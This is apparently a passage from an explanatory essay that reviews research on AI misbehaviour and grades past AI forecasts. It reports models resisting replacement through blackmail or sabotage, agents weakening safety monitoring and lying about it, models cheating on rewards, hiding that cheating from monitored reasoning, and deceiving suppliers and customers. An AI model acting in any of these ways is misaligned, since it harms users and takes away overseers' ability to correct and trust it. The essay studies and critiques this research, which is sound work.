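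As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other misconduct. No one had trained it to sabotage software or misstate its goals, but when the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, about half the time it gave a reassuring answer that contradicted the goals in its private reasoning.

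Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it often still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method researchers call inoculation prompting, worked better. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This result suggests that the other misconduct depended on the model having learned to cheat in a setting where cheating was forbidden.

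*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced both the spread of misconduct and the success of inoculation prompting, using a simpler set-up that other researchers can run. Each result was an average of four or five training runs. The study also tried to break the link between cheating and other misconduct by training the model on invented documents. The model's answers to questions suggested that it had accepted the belief the documents were meant to teach, but the misconduct spread anyway. So a change that appears to work in one test of a current model may not carry over even to another test of the same model.

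In August 2026 Anthropic tested a more recent model, a version of Claude Opus trained on 80 of Anthropic's own tasks that had loopholes. ITmedia reports that in simulations this model tried to escape its closed environment, attack other companies' systems and change its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not do so to a similar degree, and neither did Claude models already on the market.

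Astral Codex Ten reports that the later model, which Anthropic called "Hacker Opus", still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when there was no sign of grading. It did these things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The earlier finding that learned cheating can lead to worse behaviour therefore held, but this model's misconduct was much narrower. The two studies used different models and different tasks, so comparing them doesn't explain why.

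### Deliberately faulty models

Researchers who train a fault into a model on purpose call the result a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study. A mouse bred to develop tumours can show that a gene causes cancer and whether a drug shrinks the tumours, but it can't show how many wild mice have cancer. Anthropic's 2025 model similarly showed that learning to cheat can lead to sabotage and that inoculation prompting reduces the problem, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

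One can write this as

P(sabotage) = P(training produces the fault) × P(sabotage if it does)

if one ignores sabotage that has other causes. The experiment supplied only the second factor, about 12 per cent on one test. If one training run in 100 produced a model with this fault, the chance of sabotage on a similar task would be 0.12 per cent. If half of them did, it would be 6 per cent.

Some methods of creating the fault give better hints about the first factor than others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that earlier demonstrations usually relied on artificial steps, such as asking a model to cheat or training it mostly on examples of cheating. It argues that flawed rewards and enough training can produce cheating in an otherwise well-behaved model. Using 80 real tasks, as Anthropic did, is closer to ordinary training than using invented documents. Anthropic also found problems in more than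 a tenth of its tasks, so the conditions for the fault existed. But the researchers still picked the worst tasks and used them together, and Anthropic's released models, which were trained on a mixture of tasks, didn't behave the same way.

A remedy may not carry over either. Researchers who deliberately created a fault know what it is and can check whether the remedy removed it. A fault that arises by accident may have a different cause, and researchers may not know to look for it.

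### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming repeats mistakes from the study of apes in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, people took it as evidence that she could combine words to make new ones. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Funding for the research dried up after Terrace published his findings.

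Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see a similar reliance on anecdotes in AI research. One famous story is that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out machines. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that some experiments lack controls. In some, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then tell it to shut down. If the model carries on, it may seem to be protecting itself. They suggest also giving the model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers as much between desserts, its failure to shut down is weak evidence of a drive to survive.

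Their last criticism is of mental language. A paper may say that a model is "pretending" or that it "understands" it is scheming, although the same model can play many characters. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to commit crimes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes the related criticism that experiments may show what models can do when prompted without showing that they have any tendency to do it.

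A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and accepted much of it, but replied that the need for controls depends on the claim. Controls are essential for a claim about how likely a model is to misbehave, but a single case can be enough to show that a model is capable of something, if the behaviour is too complicated to be an accident. If a developer says that its model never resorts to blackmail, one example refutes this, even in a contrived scenario. The researcher added that the team behind the blackmail study had prominently described it as a stress test that did not represent normal use.

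He also defended the use of mental language. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something the deceiver doesn't believe, so deception is hard to define without mentioning beliefs. If a model plays characters, the one most users meet is the helpful assistant, and how that character tends to behave matters a great deal.

Mental language is useful if it leads to predictions that could fail. If a model wants to survive, for example, it should resist being shut down even when the instructions are clear. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up to a well-known shutdown experiment which found that much of the resistance came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. In later models too, clearer instructions should remove resistance that comes from confusion, but they would not remove a drive to survive.

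Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that AI changes too fast for such careful work. They accept that researchers sometimes have to publish quickly, but they do not accept that high stakes justify lower standards for deciding what is true.

### Controls for a study of misbehaviour

The most useful control depends on the mistake that researchers are most likely to make:

| Possible mistake | Control |
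|---|---|
| Blaming the bad examples for a change that any further training would cause | Train a second copy on the same requests with good answers |
| Blaming training for a fault the model already had | Test the model before training as well |
| Treating a lucky run as typical | Repeat the training with different random starting points |
| Choosing questions because their answers are striking | Fix the questions and scoring rules in advance |
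| Mistaking confusion for bad intent | Measure general ability and whether the answers make sense |
| Mistaking obedience or role-play for a tendency | Remove the suggestion from the prompt, or change the story |

The first control matters because even harmless training can change a model. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers to other questions counted as misaligned. If a model trained on bad advice showed a rate of 6 per cent, the harmful content of the advice might therefore not be the cause. This doesn't explain the original result with GPT-4o, because the models trained on secure code showed no comparable effect.

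Scoring needs its own checks, because most studies use another AI system as the judge. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judge and how they treated borderline scores. If two studies used different judges, a newer model could appear to give misaligned answers about a third as often as an older one, even if both behaved the same.

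Domingues and colleagues built a test that includes many of these controls. It has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and encouraging discrimination, and two AI judges from different companies score the answers. It leaves out questions about the training topic, since a model that learned to give bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. Models with the same overall rate of misconduct often misbehaved in quite different ways, which a single score would have hidden. The main gap is that each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

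These controls can show that a finding is real in the models tested. To learn whether it carries over, researchers also need to repeat the test on models of different sizes and ages, and predict the newest model's result before testing it. If an explanation based on older models correctly predicts the result for a newer one, forecasters have some reason to trust it for the next, unless developers have changed the training in a way the explanation doesn't cover.

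## How past forecasts of design, behaviour and pace turned out

People have published forecasts about AI since the 1950s. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and systems now exist that can be compared with the ones forecasters imagined. But the forecasts' accuracy is hard to judge, because the result depends heavily on who grades them and how.

### Grading an old forecast fairly

Graders should judge what the forecaster published at the time. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people unconsciously edit their memories and come to believe they were right all along. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues ignored that later statement and graded his 1965 paper, which strongly suggests that computers were near their limit.

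Graders also have to set aside what they know about the outcome. Once people learn how something turned out, they tend to think it was bound to happen, so correct forecasts look obvious and wrong ones look foolish. It helps to ask what a well-informed reader would have thought of the forecast when it appeared.

A correct forecast deserves more credit if informed people thought it unlikely when it was made. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil described a future in which people see feelings in machines. Many people now do, but the forecast was a safe one because users of the chatbot ELIZA had already done so in the 1960s. Suppose a cautious forecaster makes ten claims that informed people consider 90 per cent likely, and eight come true. A bold forecaster makes ten claims that informed people consider 10 per cent likely, and four come true. The cautious forecaster has twice as many hits but fell short of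 the expected nine, while the bold one got four when only one was expected.

Independent judges are better placed to grade a forecast than the forecaster, who has a reputation to protect. Forecasters who grade themselves can at least let readers check the grading. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, never edits a forecast after publication and gives a reason for every verdict. It graded ten of its forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20 per cent if partial hits count as misses and 70 per cent if they count as hits. The publishers advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits.

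Outside judges can also be too generous. One way to check is to show some of them a claim and others its opposite. If 60 per cent of one group accept "most people do this" and 55 per cent of the other accept "most people don't", the judges are agreeing with whatever they read.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. To grade the 2009 forecasts, Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and looked for volunteers online. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people offered to help and nine did. Each judged the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all have judged the same ones. In their instructions, the researchers stressed that a forecast had to be useful to someone planning in 1999, and a statement counted as true if it had come true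 by 2011.

The volunteers made 531 judgements. They rated a statement true in 27 per cent of these, weakly true in 15 per cent, weakly false in 14 per cent and false in 32 per cent, and could not classify it in 11 per cent. One volunteer judged all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the judgements, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about a percentage point.

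The volunteers found 42 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true, a far smaller share than Kurzweil did. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he graded 108 predictions and found 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94 per cent in total.

Part of the gap may come from how each side counted. A reader of the post announcing the volunteers' results pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions at different places. Suppose a forecaster writes that by a certain year people will carry telephones that take photographs, pay in shops and translate speech, and only the first part comes true. Someone who splits the sentence counts one correct prediction and two wrong ones, while someone who treats it as a single prediction might call it essentially correct. The same reader noted that "people do X" could mean everyone does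 it, most people do, or somebody has done it once.

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts were wrong on almost any reading. He predicted that progress in computing would have led to continued economic expansion by 2009, which was a year of deep recession. The New Atlantis highlights this example from a Forbes review by Alex Knapp, who found most of the predictions wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues considered Kurzweil's score of 42 per cent impressive because many of his statements were specific. He predicted, for example, that people would be pooling unused computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. They may be right, but nobody asked other experts in 1999 how likely the statements were, so we can't calculate how many a well-informed person would have got right. Armstrong and colleagues attribute much of Kurzweil's success to the exponential trends in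 computing that he extended. They advise paying more attention to those trends than to his judgement, since his self-assessment suggests that he doesn't learn much from feedback.

The twenty-year forecasts did worse. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that a later group of volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 the researchers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected ten men working for two months to make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals.

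The Dartmouth proposal promised much less than the thinking machine in one summer that people sometimes remember, and its wording is vague enough to make it hard to grade. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program to Dartmouth that could prove theorems in logic, which might count as a significant advance, although they had written most of it beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless judge the proposal very wrong, because all the tasks turned out much harder than it suggested.

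In 1955 it would have been difficult to see that tasks people find easy, such as recognising a face, are often harder to program than tasks they find hard, such as complicated arithmetic. Researchers later called this Moravec's paradox. The four men knew as much about computers as almost anyone, had divided the problem into sensible parts, and had solved hard problems before by starting with simple models. Computers already did arithmetic that only highly skilled people could do, so understanding a sentence did not seem likely to be harder.

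There were some reasons for doubt even then. Philosophers had spent centuries describing how complicated the mind is, and the early successes might have been on the easy problems. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, less than half as much as the Manchester computer that Turing wrote about. If a machine that small could think, most of the brain would have to be unnecessary for thinking.

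In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully achieved any of the tasks. Today's models use language, solve problems that had defeated mathematicians, and do a growing share of the research that improves them. So the claim that machines could do these things has held up, but the method was wrong. Nobody has described language precisely enough to write it out as a program. Developers described a way of learning instead, and the networks extracted the rest from examples. (Neural networks were on the Dartmouth agenda too, as one topic among several.)

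### Hand-written goals, copied brains and AI services

Later forecasters also expected people to write down the important parts of an AI system. Armstrong and colleagues assumed in 2014 that most AI goals would be simple, which fits a program whose designer types in a goal. The agents of 2026 acquire any goals they have during training, and nobody can find those goals by reading the code.

Another expected route to human-like AI was to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was one of the few plans for which there was a convincing case that hard work alone would be enough. Nobody has done it. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The forecast was conditional on the work being done, so the lack of a simulated human brain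 doesn't refute it. But anyone who expected this route to produce the first human-like AI was wrong, even though the argument for it was unusually detailed.

Eric Drexler came closer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI would probably develop as a growing range of services, each performing a limited task, rather than as a single agent with its own long-term goals. Some services would help develop others, so AI research could speed up without any such agent.

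Much of Drexler's forecast looks right. Companies sell AI as a service, most uses are bounded tasks, and AI does a good deal of AI research. But the forecast suggests many specialised systems, whereas one language model now writes code, translates and answers medical questions. Developers also run these models as agents that work on a task for hours with little supervision. An agent working for a customer could still be called a service, but then the word covers nearly anything a company might sell, and the forecast loses much of its content. The forecast deserves credit mainly for predicting automated AI research, because that prediction could have failed.

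### Self-preservation under threat of replacement

The two best-known forecasts of behaviour date from 2007 and 2011. In the first, Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would protect themselves and seek resources. In the second, Ring and Orseau predicted that several types of ideal agent would take control of their own reward signal. Omohundro gave no date and no measure of "sufficiently advanced", so a well-behaved model can't refute his forecast. Misbehaviour supports it only if the model misbehaved for roughly the reason he gave, which is that doing so helped it achieve some other goal.

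In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail when it was about to be replaced, which seems to match his account. In a report partly reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic wrote that models from every major provider it tested were sometimes willing to do such things, and that the cause was "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The company knew of no such case outside experiments.

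The prompt may explain much of this. Scale AI's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* describes an attempt to build a similar test. Opus 4 recognised the first version as a test without being asked whether it was one, and did so again after the researchers changed all the names. The post also notes that Anthropic's prompt told the model that alternatives such as appealing to the chief executive were impossible or had already failed. A model told that nothing else would work might reasonably conclude that the story's author wants blackmail.

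In a Google DeepMind simulation described in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Gemini model summarised a budget that recommended replacing the model, and it sabotaged the work in 6.2 per cent of runs. When the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (its parameters) from the prompt, the rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Omohundro would expect this, since an agent has less reason to protect itself when nothing threatens it. But the sentence is also a strong hint that the story is about an AI fighting for its life, and removing that hint could also explain the drop. To separate the two explanations, researchers could replace the sentence with one that is equally dramatic but doesn't threaten the model's goal, or keep the threat and assure the model that its successor will pursue the same goal.

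A third possibility is that models imitate the many stories in which a machine resists being shut down. Anthropic's remedy seems to support this, though training on scenarios similar to the test could remove the behaviour whatever had caused it. According to The Next Web (2026), the company wrote new training examples in which fictional AI characters face similar pressure, behave well and explain why. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail in every run of the test.

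Forecasters need to know whether a model behaves harmfully because it is role-playing or because it is planning to protect a goal. Role-playing should change with the stories in the training data, while planning to protect a goal should get stronger as models get better at planning. The Next Web objects that the role-playing explanation makes little difference because the victim suffers the same harm either way, but that is true only from the victim's point of view.

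*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar failures in newer models. In one simulation, a model working at an AI company objected to an experiment there. Ten of the twelve models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of its 20 runs, and it also suspected a test more often than any other model. Most of the other models sometimes interfered without permission but told the team. An agent following Omohundro's argument would hide its actions if disclosing them would get them reversed, so the cases where models told the team fit his forecast poorly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and adapted them to a few of the models, so these results can't be used to rank the models or to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

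### Money as a means and money as the score

There is less evidence that AI systems seek resources for the reason Omohundro gave. In October 2026 the startup Andon Labs published results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. iXBT's *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026) reports that Argon came third, partly by inventing confirmation emails, lying to suppliers and refusing refunds for faulty goods. In its written reasoning, it decided to ignore one customer's request because a refund would lower its balance and therefore its score.

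Argon's task was to make money, and it was scored on its final bank balance, which explains its apparent greed. Omohundro's chess computer would seek money only as a means of winning games. The result is therefore better evidence that a model will treat people badly to raise a score than that it will seek money as a means to other goals. A fairer test of the forecast would give an agent a task unrelated to business, let it earn or keep money along the way, and see whether it collects more than it needs.

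### Getting round obstacles

Some incidents outside laboratories also resemble the forecasts. A volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free charting program, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026.

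Four days later OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Over-persistence and self-preservation can both lead an agent to act against a monitor that blocks its task. Once the task is over, only an agent that wants to stay in operation should have a reason to continue. The DeepMind researchers found something similar to over-persistence in Gemini, which they called overeagerness. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the testing system made stronger attempts to provoke misbehaviour. The researchers attributed much of this to overeagerness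 and role-play, and concluded that the models had no coherent harmful aims.

OpenAI's cases prove that its agents can do these things, but not how often they do them, because nobody outside the company knows how many runs went well or how many cases remain unpublished.

### Gaming the reward

The forecast that AI systems would game their rewards has the best record. Models at several companies have cheated in training and in tests without being asked to. But Ring and Orseau described agents that aim for reward, and as Turner argued, a trained model need not. Training may simply have reinforced shortcuts that happened to score well. Anthropic's "Hacker Opus", which misbehaved when it detected that it was being graded, is closer to the original forecast because it seemed to be aiming for the grade.

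*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that shows how training can produce concealment without a plan to deceive. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same.

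If the model cheated 100 times at the start and 126 times at the end, it would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Someone who counted only the admissions would think cheating had fallen by a tenth, even though it had risen by a quarter.

In Google's tests, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when given tempting opportunities, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that it was also less inclined than its predecessor to press ahead with impossible tasks. These results are weak evidence against the forecast that all capable models will attack their safeguards, because Argon was also much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise a test, and Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on how much that affected its behaviour.

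The strong version of Omohundro's thesis, that nearly all advanced systems would have these drives, has done poorly so far. Most models behave well in most runs, even in scenarios built to make them fail, and changing the wording or training can remove the harmful behaviour. Some reassuring forecasts have also done poorly. Models have blackmailed people, lied to suppliers and weakened their own monitoring although nobody designed them to, so harmful behaviour doesn't require a designer who wants it. LeCun's narrower claim, that AI would have to be specifically designed to take over, remains untested.

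### AI 2027 and its pace

Forecasts of pace are easier to grade, as long as the forecaster gave numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others gave many in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress published in April 2025. Kokotajlo was already well regarded for his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that earlier scenario a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he was not an independent judge.

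Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. In July they raised this estimate to about 75 per cent, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

*AI 2027*'s forecasts of individual quantities varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The score reached 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

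Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and combined these into a single figure of between 58 and 66 per cent, depending on the method. Without grouping, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84. If one category contains four measures that are exactly on pace and another contains a single measure at 40 per cent, the five measures average 88 per cent but the two categories average 70. Grouping stops a topic from counting four times because the scenario mentioned it four times, but it also gives a lot of weight to a doubtful measure that is alone in its category.

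One such measure was how much AI speeds up AI research. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that its low score came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. Suppose forecasters believe AI makes research 20 per cent faster and expect this to double within a year. They later decide the true figure was 5 per cent at the start and 20 per cent at the end. The speed-up has quadrupled, but measured from the original estimate it hasn't changed.

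The authors judged most of their non-numerical predictions to be on pace, but they graded these fairly leniently. For example, they had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They found no especially large amount of such use, so a strict grader would have marked that detail wrong, but they considered the "spirit" of the prediction correct because agents were working more independently.

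At 65 per cent of the pace, events take about 1.5 times as long. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, the same calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the 65 per cent dates later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

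Not everyone involved expected the scenario's dates. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the forecast behind the timeline, had predicted that AI would take about three times as long to surpass human programmers as the other forecasters thought.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also forecast fast progress, but it is harder to grade because its main dates haven't arrived. A two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum treats Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 as unresolved. It puts AI companies' revenue at no more than about $60 billion a year in March 2026, well below the $100 billion he had sketched. *AI 2027*, by contrast, had slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

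### titotal's criticism of the model

A forecast can be roughly right about pace even if the reasoning behind it is poor. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the reasoning behind AI 2027's model of when AI would surpass human programmers. One version of the model extended METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. titotal found little justification for that curve in theory or in the data.

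The assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes T months, then the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, no matter how short it was at the start. The model's dates therefore depend little on what AI can do now. If an AI needs 10 more doublings, they take about 33 months on this curve. If its starting time horizon is a sixteenth as long, it needs 14 doublings, which take about 39 months. If every doubling took five months, the waits would be 50 and 70 months.

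An AI that can do any one-year project may not need many new skills to do a two-year one, and METR's own data suggest that doublings have become faster. These are reasons to expect some acceleration in growth, but they don't support the particular figure of 10 per cent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have since built a new model and acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared of the predicted time horizons. Horizons grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace of a central path through the original model. A good result in the first year could do little to answer titotal's objection, because the accelerating curve is still close to steady five-month doublings at that point. After one year, steady growth produces 2.4 doublings and the accelerating curve produces 2.6, a difference of only 15 per cent in the length of the horizon. After three years, the accelerating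 curve is about 30 times as high.

### The forecasts compared

| Claim | Date | Specificity | Outcome | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summer's work at Dartmouth will significantly advance machine intelligence | 1955 | Date and tasks, but no measure of success | Much too optimistic; machines did the tasks decades later | Success came from learning, not from precise descriptions of thought |
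| Kurzweil's 172 statements about 2009 | 1999 | Often high | 42% true or weakly true | Trends in computing; some claims were already likely |
| Advanced AI will protect itself (Omohundro) | 2007 | No date or level of ability | Seen in some tests, absent from newer Claude models in the same test | Imitation of stories; prompts that leave no alternative |
| Advanced AI will seek resources (Omohundro) | 2007 | No date or level of ability | No clear case here | Money was the score; over-persistence |
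| Ideal agents will take over their reward signal (Ring and Orseau) | 2011 | Exact, but conditional on the type of agent | Cheating is common; control of the signal itself is rarer | Training reinforces shortcuts that the model need not plan |
| AI goals will mostly be simple (Armstrong and colleagues) | 2014 | Low | Wrong for language models | None needed |
| AI will develop as many services (Drexler) | 2019 | Low | Right about automated research, partly wrong about specialised systems | "Service" can cover almost any product |
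| *AI 2027*'s figures for 2025 | 2025 | High | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% | The result depends on how one groups the measures |
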